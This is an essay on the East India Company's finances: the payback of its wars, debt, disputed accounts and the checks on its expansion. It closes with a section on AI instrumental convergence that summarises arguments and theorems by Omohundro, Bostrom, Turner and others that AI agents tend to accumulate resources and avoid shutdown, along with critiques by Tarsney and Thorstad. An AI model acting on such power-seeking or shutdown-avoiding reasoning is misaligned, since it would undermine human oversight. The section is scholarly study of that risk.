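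The figure for 1826–27 overstates the year's revenue because it includes £0.55 million of the indemnity that Burma paid after the war and £0.62 million of profits that a government bank at Madras had built up since 1806. Without these two sums, gross revenue would have risen by 35 per cent since 1809–10.

Two years of relative peace, 1813–14 and 1822–23, make a fairer comparison. Between them, receipts from the ceded and conquered provinces rose by £1.56 million after local costs. Military charges rose by £1.37 million and spending on buildings and fortifications by £0.44 million, together more than the new receipts. Yet the Indian surplus grew by £1.22 million, while Bengal's salt and opium brought in £1.25 million more after costs. The Company's best year in this period therefore seems to have owed more to salt and opium than to conquest.

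This comparison slightly understates what the conquests yielded, because in 1815–16 Bengal moved Cuttack, which the Company had taken in 1803, to its list of original possessions. But the account also overstates the net yield of these provinces, because the charges set against them leave out the cost of general civil government as well as garrisons, according to its explanatory notes.

### When does a conquest reduce debt?

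A conquest reduces debt only if the land's net yield, less the cost of its permanent garrison, is greater than the interest on the cost of the war. Suppose that Y is the yearly net yield, G the yearly cost of the garrison, C the cost of the war and r the interest rate. The condition is then:

Y − G > r × C

If the land passes, the Company can repay the loan from what is left each year, which takes −ln(1 − rC/(Y − G)) / ln(1 + r) years.

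Six per cent is a reasonable interest rate for the years after 1814. In 1814–15 the Company's interest payments came to 5.6 per cent of its interest-bearing debt in India. In 1823–24 it paid the Nizam £1,201,201 to end a yearly payment of £72,072, or 6 per cent of that sum.

At that rate, a war that cost £10 million would add £600,000 a year in interest. If the new land left £1 million a year after paying for its garrison, the Company would need about sixteen years to repay the loan. If it left £700,000, repayment would take thirty-three years. Between 1814 and 1857 the Company's longest gap between major wars was thirteen years, so a conquest could easily pass the test and still leave debt when the next war began. Each year without revenue before the first harvest added another 6 per cent to the debt.

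The Awadh cession of 1801 probably paid for itself, because the Company had no war loan to repay and the land yielded more revenue than its troops cost. This comparison doesn't deduct any share of the cost of general government.

### The Maratha war of 1817–18

In 1816–17 the Company's Maratha lands yielded £1.32 million after local costs. By 1821–22 they yielded £2.27 million, and the districts around the Narmada river in central India, most of them won in the same war, yielded another £0.47 million. The total increase was about £1.4 million a year. A companion account in the Journal of the House of Lords shows that about £0.18 million of this came from the older Maratha lands under Bengal, so the war added slightly less.

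The cost of the war is much harder to estimate, because the account does not separate spending on the campaign from spending on the rest of the army. One way is to treat military charges in an earlier year as normal and count everything above that level as the cost of the war, but the result depends heavily on the year chosen. The figures below are rough and in millions of pounds.

| | Compared with 1816–17 | Compared with 1813–14 |
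|---|---|---|
| Extra military charges, 1817–18 to 1821–22 | 4.6 | 13.7 |
| Yearly interest on that sum at 6 per cent | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Lasting increase in military charges by 1822–23 | none | 1.4 |
| Extra yield from the new land | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Left over each year | +1.1 | −0.8 |

With 1816–17 as the baseline, the Company could have repaid the war's cost in about four years, but with 1813–14 as the baseline, the war never paid for itself.

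Neither year is a very good baseline. By 1816–17 the Company had just fought Nepal and was still spending £1.8 million a year more on its armies than in 1813–14, so measuring from 1816–17 leaves out part of the cost of expansion. Measuring from 1813–14 counts troops that the Company may have raised because of Nepal as a cost of the Maratha war. It also leaves out about £5 million that the Maratha and Narmada lands brought in above the 1816–17 level during the same five years. If the Company had used all of that money to borrow less, the yearly shortfall would have been about £0.5 million instead of £0.8 million.

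The earlier baseline is probably more accurate, because the garrisons that Peers counts for the newly annexed territory were larger than the army's entire increase since 1813–14. If he is right, most of the lasting rise in military charges came from garrisoning the new land, and very little of the £1.4 million was left to pay interest.

The Marquess of Hastings thought the Company's finances had held up well. According to Banerjea, he argued that the Indian treasuries held £12.2 million in April 1821, £6.2 million more than in April 1814. Banerjea adds that this increase was larger than the growth of the debt. But Banerjea's own figures show the debt growing by £8.9 million in the six years to April 1820, so the claim can be right only if the Company repaid at least £2.7 million during the following year. It repaid £5.3 million between 1820 and 1824, helped by rising income from salt and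 opium.

### The Burma war

The first Burma war fell so far short of paying for itself that the choice of baseline hardly matters. Military charges were £8.66 million in 1823–24, the last year before the war. Over the next three years they exceeded that level by a total of £8.9 million. Some of this paid for the siege of Bharatpur, a fortress state near Agra, in the winter of 1825–26, but the total leaves out war bills that arrived late. James Melvill, the Company's auditor of India accounts, gave Parliament a breakdown of spending for 1827–28, printed in the Journal of the House of Lords. It shows that Madras was still paying about £300,000 of arrears from the war that year.

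In return, the conquered coast of Arakan and Tenasserim produced £70,736 of revenue in 1826–27, which left £42,000 after local costs. Burma also agreed to pay an indemnity of one crore of rupees, or about £1 million. If the Company put all of that towards its loans, the remaining £7.9 million of debt would cost about £475,000 a year in interest. The £42,000 was less than a tenth of that, before subtracting the cost of troops to guard the territory.

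These receipts do not seem to include Assam, which the Company also gained, but Assam would have had to yield more than £400,000 a year, after all its costs, to change the answer. The poor return is less surprising if, as Peers argues, the Company went to war over its frontier and reputation rather than revenue.

### From 1792 to 1858

Banerjea's longer series gives the following totals, in millions of pounds. The debt figures before 1834 leave out what the Company owed in London.

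| Year | Gross revenue in India | Charges and interest in India | Debt at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1792–93 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| 1808–09 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 30.9 |
| 1828–29 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 47.3 |
| 1838–39 | 21.2 | 18.7 | 34.0 |
| 1848–49 | 25.4 | 23.8 | 51.1 |
| 1856–57 | 31.7 | 28.1 | 59.4 |
| 1857–58 | 31.7 | 35.1 | 69.5 |

The debt fell for a long period only once, in the 1830s. Those years were mostly peaceful and Bentinck had cut spending, but the largest single contribution to the fall came from outside the Indian revenues. When the Company stopped trading in 1834, it used £9.9 million of its commercial assets to pay off debt.

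War then pushed the debt up again. The Company ran a deficit every year from 1839–40 to 1848–49, totalling £15 million, while it fought in Afghanistan, Sindh, Gwalior and the Punjab. By one estimate, the Afghan war alone cost £15 million. The Company gained no land from that war, so the whole cost was a loss.

Lord Dalhousie estimated in 1856 that recent annexations had added £4.33 million to yearly revenue, including £1.5 million from the Punjab and £1.45 million from Awadh. Yet a surplus of £0.4 million in 1850–51 had become a deficit of £0.1 million by 1856–57. Dalhousie blamed the larger deficits of 1853–55 on public works. Banerjea thinks this explains much of those deficits, but not all. If the works later raised revenue or trade, the deficits make the annexations look worse financially than they were.

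Once payments in London are included, Banerjea's appendix shows thirteen surpluses between 1814–15 and 1857–58, worth £8.9 million, and thirty-one deficits, worth £49.5 million, or £41.6 million without the year of the great rebellion. Before those payments, the Company's governments in India took in more than they spent every year from 1828–29 to 1856–57. In 1839–40, for example, costs in London turned a surplus of about £0.5 million in India into a deficit of £2.1 million. Part of the money missing from the Indian treasury therefore went to Britain.

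The debt did not grow much faster than revenue either, though conquest had enlarged both. In 1857 it was 188 per cent of a year's revenue, about the same as in 1809. Interest fell from 13 per cent of revenue to 8 per cent over the same period because the Company could borrow at lower rates. The army took about 34 per cent of gross revenue in both 1835–36 and 1856–57, not counting military buildings or spending in England.

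The Company's directors tried to explain this in the late 1820s, blaming wars less than "continual progressive augmentations of charge in every department", which had used up every increase in revenue. A few years later Holt Mackenzie, the Bengal finance official, told a parliamentary committee that all governments tend to find new things to spend money on, and that in India every attempt to control the spending also cost money. If the directors and Mackenzie were right, a conquest could pass the payback test and still not reduce the debt, because officials would spend the gain.

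### Why the published figures disagree

Anyone who looks up the Company's deficit for a particular year is likely to find several different answers. The figures for 1825–26 show why.

| Measure for 1825–26 | £ million |
|---|---|
| Gross revenue of the three presidencies | 21.10 |
| Revenue after collection costs, pensions and advances for making salt and opium | 16.06 |
| Deficit in India | 3.04 |
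| Deficit with London included, account of 1830 | 4.86 |
| Deficit with London included, Melvill | 4.88 |
| Deficit with London included, Banerjea | 4.95 |

The biggest differences depend on whether the figures use gross or net revenue and whether they include London. The last three figures measure much the same thing, and Melvill attributed the small gap between his results and the earlier accounts to "Adjustments". A historian who compares gross revenue in one year with net revenue in another could easily mistake the change of measure for a collapse or a boom.

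Gross revenue can also rise without any gain to the treasury. In 1822–23 Bombay recorded £1.16 million from selling opium grown in Malwa, in central India, but spent £1.19 million on the same trade. The trade added more than £1 million to the Company's gross revenue that year while losing money.

From 1823–24, the final column of the account of 1830, headed "General Result", equals the Indian balance less the payments in London. Before then it does not, and in nearly every year the printed result is better than the neighbouring columns imply, by as much as £217,000. In 1809–10, for example, those columns imply a deficit of £906,000, but the Journal of the House of Lords prints £731,000. None of the footnotes explains the difference. The clerks may have been correcting for stores that the Company had counted both in London and in India.

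The footnotes explain some other oddities. The deficit of £0.73 million in 1823–24 includes the single payment to the Nizam, without which the Company would have had a surplus of £0.47 million. For 1818–19, one table gives a deficit in India of £43,000 and another gives £239,000. The second seems to include the cost of guarding Napoleon on St Helena, which the first leaves out because Indian revenues did not pay for it.

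Banerjea's long series also has problems. In his table of Indian revenue and spending, the large surpluses for 1810–11 to 1813–14 leave out interest, while the figures for later years include it. In 1831–32 revenue and charges both drop by more than £3 million, which looks like a change of method. He also gives totals of £3.7 million in surpluses and £21.2 million in deficits for the Company's last quarter-century, but his appendix shows that these cover the twenty years before 1834.

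The Company's contemporaries had the same trouble. James Pennington, who examined the books for Parliament, could not match the yearly results to the growth of the debt. He decided that they were "statements" rather than accounts, and Mackenzie agreed. The broad trends are reliable enough, because revenue, army costs and debt all moved by many millions of pounds, but a difference of £100,000 is too small to support an argument.

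### Who gained when the treasury did not

The treasury's costs were often income for other people. Between 1809–10 and 1826–27 the Company paid £31 million in interest to its creditors in India, many of whom were its own employees. That was about as much as its total debt there in 1809.

The army also gained, in Britain as well as in India. In 1827–28 the Company made territorial payments of £1.24 million in England, besides £0.81 million for stores shipped to India. Half of the £1.24 million went on royal troops who were serving or had served in India, the passage of soldiers, and the pay of Company officers on leave or in retirement. That year the Company paid out £600,905 of prize money from the Deccan campaigns, which it had wrongly counted as revenue in earlier years.

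Some of the money went to Indians. According to Melvill's breakdown, about £1.4 million of the 1827–28 land revenue went on stipends, pensions and charitable allowances, many of which the Company owed under its treaties. The family of the nawabs of Bengal received another £260,000 or so. Sepoys, clerks and contractors also lived on the Company's spending.

Shareholders had the safest position of all after 1833. That year, Parliament charged the Company's debts to the revenues of its Indian territories, so neither directors nor shareholders were liable for them (Nogues-Marco 2020, *Measuring Colonial Extraction*). It also guaranteed the dividend, which the Company had to pay out of Indian revenue before meeting other charges. Shareholders therefore lost nothing if a war failed to pay, but they could not expect a higher dividend if it succeeded.

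The people of India carried the risk instead. In 1859 the politician John Bright told the Commons that the Afghan war had imposed on them "the burden of a policy with which they had nothing to do". He thought Britain should have paid for the war because its cabinet had ordered it.

Nogues-Marco uses the Company's budgets to measure what Indian nationalists and Marxists call the "drain" of wealth from India to Britain. The three channels she counts are heavy land tax, spending on the army and administration that served the empire rather than India, and unrequited exports, which are goods that left India without payment from Britain. In an early example of such exports, the Company bought its cargoes with Bengal's taxes. She concludes that the figures support the Marxist view that a drain took place.

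Other economic historians doubt this. Morris D. Morris argued in 1963 that low productivity held India back, and that British rule probably helped the economy by providing order, more efficient administration and better transport. Roy considers the drain hard to define and harder to measure, and puts more weight on India's shortage of land and capital relative to labour. Irfan Habib accused historians of this school of studying a colonial economy without noticing colonialism.

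Much of the disagreement is over how much of the army's cost was a loss to Indians. If its victories brought a peace that let farmers and merchants produce more, Indians got something for their taxes. The wages of a sepoy from Awadh also stayed largely in India, unlike the pension of a retired colonel in England. Indian rulers had spent much of their revenue on soldiers too, so Indians would have borne some of the burden even without the Company.

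Nogues-Marco acknowledges limits to her measure. It covers only legal transfers recorded in the accounts, so it leaves out bribes and other corrupt gains, and the true transfer was probably larger. The accounts also mix trade with government, which makes it hard to tell how much of the debt came from ruling India. A drain also does not prove that the Company made India poor, and she leaves its effect on India's later development for further research.

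## What slowed or stopped the expansion?

Before 1857, the Company's expansion never stopped for longer than about thirteen years. Parliament outlawed wars of conquest in 1784, but the Company took most of its territory after that. New governors with orders to save money slowed the expansion more than the law did. The rebellion of 1857 ended the Company's rule, but the Crown kept the Company's land tax, its debts and part of its army.

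### The ban on conquest

Clive had wanted to stop at Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, and thought any scheme to go further "extravagantly ambitious and absurd". The House of Commons took the same view in a unanimous resolution of 1782. Two years later Parliament wrote it into law, in a clause quoted in Hansard, and called schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation".

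Under the Act, a governor-general needed orders from London to start a war. He could act without them only if an enemy had attacked, or was preparing to attack, the Company or a state it had promised to defend. Each treaty of protection the Company signed widened this exception. Cornwallis went to war with Mysore in 1790 after Tipu Sultan attacked Travancore, an ally, and he took a large part of Tipu's land.

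Parliament repeated the ban in the *East India Company Act 1793*, but the opening section of the same law let the Company keep its "lately obtained" territories and their revenues for another twenty years. Those territories must have included the land won from Mysore.

In the spring of 1805 Philip Francis asked the Commons to reaffirm the ban, in a debate reported in Hansard's *State of Affairs in India*. Castlereagh called an absolute ban "futile and absurd", because it would leave the Company unable to defend itself. He also denied that taking over Awadh's districts and the Carnatic counted as acquiring territory, since both states had depended on the Company since 1765. The prime minister, William Pitt the Younger, who had also been in office when Parliament passed the Act of 1784, agreed that nobody should fight for territory. But he thought the winner of a just war could take land for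 security or as compensation.

Charles James Fox, the opposition leader, answered that the resolution of 1782 had made a stronger claim, that more territory in India would do harm however the war began. If safety could justify conquest, he said, nobody could be at peace "while there was another man alive who had strength enough to knock him down". The House set Francis's motion aside by 105 votes to 46.

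Fox was right about the exception, because a governor-general who wanted a war could usually find a threat. Parliament also had to judge that threat from the governor-general's own papers. Francis pointed out that Indian rulers had no ambassadors in London to give their side. In 1806 the MP James Paull brought charges against Wellesley over Awadh, but the Commons never impeached Wellesley.

The ban may have had some effect at first. The Company fought only one major war in India between 1784 and 1798, and Sir John Shore refused to seize the Carnatic districts by force. But the Company was also short of money in those years. After 1798 the ban did not interrupt the loop, though it gave governors a reason to describe their wars as defensive.

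### How late London heard about its wars

The Act also required the government in India to report any war, with its reasons, "by the most expeditious means they can devise", as Hansard records. In March 1804 Francis asked for the papers on the war with Sindhia. He reckoned that Wellesley had given the orders more than eight months before. Castlereagh replied that the latest letters from Madras were dated 1 September, and that the House should not judge a war still in progress until it had all the facts. Neither man knew that Sir Arthur Wellesley had made peace with Sindhia more than ten weeks earlier.

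London was even worse informed about the war with Holkar, which began on 16 April 1804. According to Hansard, ministers still had no direct account of it on 25 June 1805. The French had captured a packet of dispatches sent by ship, and the government learned what was in it from a translation in the *Moniteur*, a Paris newspaper.

When letters did arrive, the directors, who had to find the money, could not send a political reply without the Board of Control's approval. Ministers had been claiming that the directors approved of Wellesley's conduct, but in 1805 two directors, Charles Grant and a Mr Huddleston, told the Commons that the directors had never had the chance to discuss his treaty with the Peshwa, which had led to the war.

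The delay gave a governor-general a year or more to win a war. London then had to decide whether to give back a conquest, which was much harder than forbidding one. But faster mail did not make London more cautious. By the 1850s steamships and the route through Egypt had cut the journey to about six weeks, yet London approved the annexation of Awadh in advance. According to John Bright, the British cabinet had also ordered the Afghan war of 1839.

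### Wellesley's removal and the economies of 1805–07

Ministers removed Richard Wellesley in 1805 by sending Lord Cornwallis to replace him. The Crown does not seem to have used its formal power to dismiss him, although his removal is usually called a recall. According to Hansard, an MP said a year later that no ministry had used that power since 1784. One supporter of the change described it as "substituting the olive branch for the sword". Huddleston, another supporter, thought that news of a recent defeat in India had made many people see the risks of Wellesley's policy.

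Cornwallis died in October 1805, about two months after taking over. His successor, Sir George Barlow, made peace quickly. He let Sindhia have the fortress of Gwalior and the territory of Gohad, and gave Holkar back his former lands. Barlow had sat on Wellesley's council and, according to Francis, had supported all his measures. So London could change the policy without finding a governor who had always opposed it, at least when the treasury was short of money.

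The savings came more slowly. The Company's deficit peaked in 1806–07, after the fighting had ended. By Banerjea's figures, revenue in India did not cover charges and interest there until about 1808–09. The army also stayed large. Military charges were about £1.5 million higher in 1809–10 than in 1802–03, when the Company was already preparing for war.

Sir Arthur Wellesley had explained why in 1806. The Company had set aside nine battalions to protect Sindhia and the ruler of Gohad, and Barlow's treaties made them unnecessary there. Sir Arthur still thought it unsafe to disband any of them, because the Company would need some in Bundelkhand and the rest were barely enough to guard its other new land.

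Ministers appointed Barlow governor-general in 1806 and replaced him twelve days later, although the directors wanted him to stay. Lord Minto, who took over in 1807, sent expeditions against French and Dutch islands but made no large conquests in India. The pause lasted until 1814, when the Marquess of Hastings went to war with Nepal. Three years later he broke the power of the Maratha states that Barlow had left in place.

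The directors tried the same remedy after the Burma war began. Peers notes that they wanted to recall Lord Amherst, but the Board of Control opposed them, and he stayed until 1828. The directors could pause the loop by replacing a governor-general only when ministers agreed.

### Bentinck's cuts, 1828–35

The exact amount William Bentinck saved after he arrived in 1828 is uncertain, because an apparent change of accounting method in 1831–32 could explain the whole drop in charges. The surplus is a better guide, since the change lowered revenue and charges by similar amounts.

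In Banerjea's series, the surplus before payments in London rose by about £1.5 million, from about £1.0 million in 1828–29 to £2.5 million in 1838–39. The Company's debt had also fallen, mostly because its commercial assets were used to pay it down. At 5 per cent interest, the fall in debt would have saved nearly £0.7 million a year. That leaves about £0.8 million of the rise to be explained by Bentinck's spending cuts and any growth in revenue together.

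In November 1828 Bentinck enforced a cut that Hastings had put off, reducing officers' field allowance, known as batta. The saving was tiny compared with the cost of the army, but officers regarded the allowance as part of their pay and protested bitterly. Peers concludes that London only partly succeeded in restraining the army. Bentinck eventually accepted that British rule depended on the army and that its interests were too deeply entrenched.

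Cutting spending on the sepoys was more dangerous. In 1824 the 47th Bengal regiment refused to march from Barrackpore, near Calcutta, towards the war in Burma. The government customarily helped sepoys carry their baggage when animals were scarce, but this time it did not. It had also failed to supply new knapsacks, although it was already deducting the cost from their pay. The commander-in-chief sent troops against them, and probably more than 300 people died. Peers treats the mutiny as a labour dispute that began because the government had changed the terms of service without the sepoys' agreement. Any governor who wanted a cheaper army had to consider the risk of another mutiny.

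Bentinck's cuts helped to pause large annexations, but they may also have made the next war easier to begin, because a government that had repaid debt and restored its credit could borrow again. The Company went to war with Nepal in 1814, Burma in 1824 and Afghanistan in 1839, and its Indian accounts had shown a healthy surplus shortly before each war. These three cases suggest that a spending cut could restrain the Company only while money was short. They do not prove that surpluses caused wars, and the Company annexed Sindh and the Punjab while its treasury was in trouble.

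### Poorer land and dearer conquests

The details of Sir Arthur's estimate in Hansard show why the gains since 1802–03 added so little to the treasury. The split of civil costs in this table is approximate.

| Yearly gains | £ | Yearly costs | £ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and customs revenue, after collection | 835,000 | Pensions and land grants to Indian rulers | 384,000 |
| Subsidies and similar payments | 368,000 | New judges, collectors and other officials | 94,000 |
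| | | Extra troops | 705,000 |
| **Total** | **1,204,000** | **Total** | **1,183,000** |

The £21,000 left over would have paid the interest on a loan of only £210,000 at 10 per cent. Sir Arthur had deliberately assumed low revenues, so the real result was probably better. But nearly a third of the gains went to people such as Sindhia's family and the Mughal royal family at Delhi, whom the Company had to pay for its new position in northern India.

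Even land taken by treaty could need an army before it yielded revenue. In the districts that Awadh ceded in 1801, the new government demanded more from local rajas who had forts and thousands of armed followers. According to Paull's charges, which are openly hostile to Wellesley, the raja of Sasni objected to the terms and asked for changes. The Company besieged him in December 1802. Its first assault failed, the commander-in-chief had to bring reinforcements, and the raja escaped in February. Two more forts held out until late February and mid-March. These sieges made the Awadh cession a little less profitable than the civil accounts suggest, though the land was rich enough to cover their cost.

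Much of the land the Company took later, in Sindh, the Punjab and coastal Burma, was poorer. But returns did not fall with every annexation. In 1856 the Company took the rest of Awadh, one of the richest states left in India, without a war.

Huddleston warned in 1805 that the Company's expenses were rising as fast as its revenues. He was broadly right, but low returns did not stop the Company from expanding. Revenue from poor land covered less of the cost of expansion, so the Company relied more on salt, opium and new loans. By 1856 it was also running out of independent states to conquer in India.

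### The rebellion of 1857 and the transfer to the Crown

In 1857 most of the Bengal army rebelled. Peers sees a parallel with Barrackpore. The government had recently required new recruits to serve wherever it sent them, and the sepoys thought it valued them less than before. Many sepoys came from Awadh, which the Company had annexed in 1856, and peasants and landholders there also joined the revolt.

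By Banerjea's figures, charges and interest in India rose by £7 million in 1857–58 while revenue held steady, and the debt grew by £10.1 million. These figures leave out much of the cost, because the fighting went on after the accounts closed in April 1858. The Bank of Bengal, which handled the government's banking in Calcutta, narrowly escaped disaster.

Parliament had responded to the crisis of 1772 by lending the Company money and leaving it in charge. This time it passed the Government of India Act of 1858, which transferred the Company's possessions, armies and treaties to the Crown. The Crown's new government in India took on the Company's debts, as Castlereagh had argued it must, but Parliament charged them to Indian revenues and not to the British Treasury. Indian taxpayers therefore paid for suppressing the rebellion and for the dividends that the Company's shareholders continued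 to receive until 1874.

Parliament also added a stronger financial check than the old ban on conquest. The government now needed the consent of both Houses to spend Indian revenue on a war beyond India's frontiers, except to repel an invasion or meet some other sudden emergency. In November 1858 Queen Victoria announced that she wanted no more territory in India, and the Crown stopped annexing states whose rulers died without a natural heir.

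The 1857 rebellion ended the cycle of land revenue and conquest as the Company had run it, because the Crown took over and left the remaining Indian states in place. But the Crown also took over the land tax, the debt and a large standing army. In 1886 it annexed Upper Burma, and Parliament agreed to let Indian revenue pay for the war.

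## Why would an AI be expected to accumulate resources?

The Company's shareholders, officials and officers had different aims, and land revenue helped pay for all of those aims. Some AI researchers think resources would likewise help advanced AI systems pursue many different goals. On this view, an AI trying to cure a disease and an AI trying to make paperclips would both do better with more money, energy and computing power, so both would have a reason to acquire them.

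The argument depends on the difference between a final goal, which an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it wants only as a means. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to bring about a goal, whether or not it has feelings about that goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals.

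### Why almost any goal needs resources

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The drives he listed included self-improvement, self-protection, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. He concluded that giving a system a harmless goal would not be enough to make it harmless.

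The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns because not filing would interfere with many other things they want, and nobody would call that a drive. An AI might want resources for the same kind of reason, without feeling any urge to get them.

His case combines two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so we cannot assume that a very intelligent AI would care about human welfare. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue any means that would improve their chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so we can still predict something about such an AI.

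People often accumulate far more than they need, partly to gain status. Bostrom argues that an AI could have reasons to keep accumulating resources even if it had no rivals to impress and already had enough computers to run on. Mature technology would let it turn matter and energy into almost anything, including more computers, backup systems and defences, and would make matter and energy easier to obtain. Once an AI could build a spacecraft that made copies of itself, a single successful launch could be enough to collect the resources of a large part of the universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to protect that planet or work out how to run it better.

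Impatience would not necessarily stop the expansion either. An AI that gave less weight to resources the later they arrived would also give less weight to the future effort of getting them. If both weights shrink at about the same rate, an expedition that is worth launching now will still be worth launching in a million years.

An AI with a modest goal might still accumulate resources. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that all 32 meet the specification, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but an AI that maximises expected utility (the value of each possible result, weighted by its probability) would keep checking as long as it had no better use for the resources. Bostrom's argument requires the extra resources to have no relevant downside, which is a lot to assume.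 If each check also reduced expected utility by even a small fixed amount, the AI would eventually stop.

Bostrom also limits his claim about unlimited acquisition to an AI with no serious rivals. An agent might find that more resources were not worth the investment if it lacked technology that made them easy to acquire, or if it was competing with others of similar power. A latecomer would have nothing to collect if its rivals had already taken everything within reach. He says we do not fully understand how such competition would change the argument.

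### One outcome or three

A small example shows why an agent might favour having more options even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. Suppose an AI has to choose between two doors. The first leads to outcome A, and the second lets it choose among outcomes B, C and D. We don't know what the AI wants, so we draw each outcome's value independently from the same distribution and assume no ties.

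Suppose an agent must choose between a door that leads only to outcome A and a second door that lets it choose among B, C and D. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best, the second door is the right choice three times in four. If the second door led to nine outcomes, it would be the right choice nine times in ten. Money and computing power often work like the second door, because an agent can decide later what to do with them.

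We can get the same answer by counting instead of drawing values at random. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the 4 is behind the second door.

The result changes if the AI must give up some value to open the second door. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Outcome A is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of B, C and D is worth 0.75. If the AI loses 0.25 by opening the second door, that door is the better choice only about half the time. If it loses 0.5, the second door is better 27 per cent of the time. So an agent may have a use for resources whatever it wants, and still have no good reason to give up much for them.

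### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a much more general version of this result. It used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves step by step through a finite set of states, and its actions determine the chances of reaching each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the agent as much reward as possible.

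They keep the world fixed and vary the goal, so the average they take is over reward functions. The power of a state is how well an optimal agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step the agent has to wait. V* is the largest total reward the agent can get from s, after this discounting. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't change that. E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

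If we draw each state's reward uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a state in which the agent has shut down for good has a power of 1/2. A state where it can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two draws.

These numbers depend on which goals we consider likely. If shutdown were the only thing the agent could want, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues deal with this by taking a reward function, swapping its rewards among the states in every possible way, as in the 24 arrangements above, and counting how many of the resulting functions favour each action.

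Suppose one action lets the agent reach a part of the world that contains a copy of everything another action lets it reach, and the agent can't get to either part any other way. Then at least as many of the reshuffled reward functions favour the first action as favour the second. In the door example, B is the copy of A, and C and D are extra.

They prove a similar result for agents that maximize their average reward over the very long run. Many models represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, while staying active leads to many other states, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who moves into a ghost reaches one "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of others. Avoiding the ghost is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring.

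The theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds with the right kind of symmetry. Real AI systems rarely learn optimal policies and often cannot see the whole state of the world. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over but leave this to later work. They conjecture, but do not prove, that an optimal agent that cared enough about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

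The action that gives an agent more power is also not always the one it should take. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first move is optimal for only a third of goals, because seeking power can be a detour. Power is an average across goals, so a state that is very useful for a few goals can have more power than another state that is better for most goals.

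### Tarsney on near-absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a version of the claim that does not depend on rewards attached to states. His agents face a series of choices and chance events that ends in some outcome, and they maximise expected utility. He assumes very little about what they want. Every outcome is equally likely to be one they value highly, and they can have any pattern of preferences except valuing all outcomes equally.

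Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can bring about. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first, though it may be indifferent if it has no use for the extra option. If the first position improves on the second in every direction, so that the agent can shift the odds a little further towards whatever it wants, practically every agent will choose the first and accept at least a small risk to reach it.

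Money, energy and computing power may help an agent with almost any goal. Tarsney calls this link between resources and goals somewhat tenuous, because treating a resource as useful for every possible goal takes a good deal of idealisation. Few real choices help with every goal, since taking one path usually closes off another.

He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. His proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the rest are equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten possible outcomes, the expected utilities are as follows:

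| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and the other wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We therefore need to know something about an agent's goals to predict which position it would choose, but the argument was meant to work without that knowledge.

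This difficulty mostly disappears if an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could do better than that, whatever it wanted, and near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. An agent with little influence might sacrifice a lot for a chance of it. Tarsney makes an exception for agents that already expect to do very well and for cases where seeking power requires very large sacrifices. If AI systems instead exist alongside many others of similar power, where seeking more is risky and means giving up other good things, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

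An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Once they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one friend's power limits another's. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that sought power would also need to take it from others.

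### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents would therefore pursue power. The third and strongest, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Thorstad thinks only the third claim would justify the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity, and that nobody has established that claim.

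Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might likewise find power useful and still refuse to harm people to get it.

The usual informal reply is that developers will fail to give AI systems such values. Thorstad accepts that they will make some mistakes, but a small one, such as an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, would hardly be a catastrophe. The argument works only if an AI gives far too little weight to human disempowerment. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which rejected it on moral grounds.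 He argues that systems trained on vast amounts of human writing are much less likely to misread a goal so badly.

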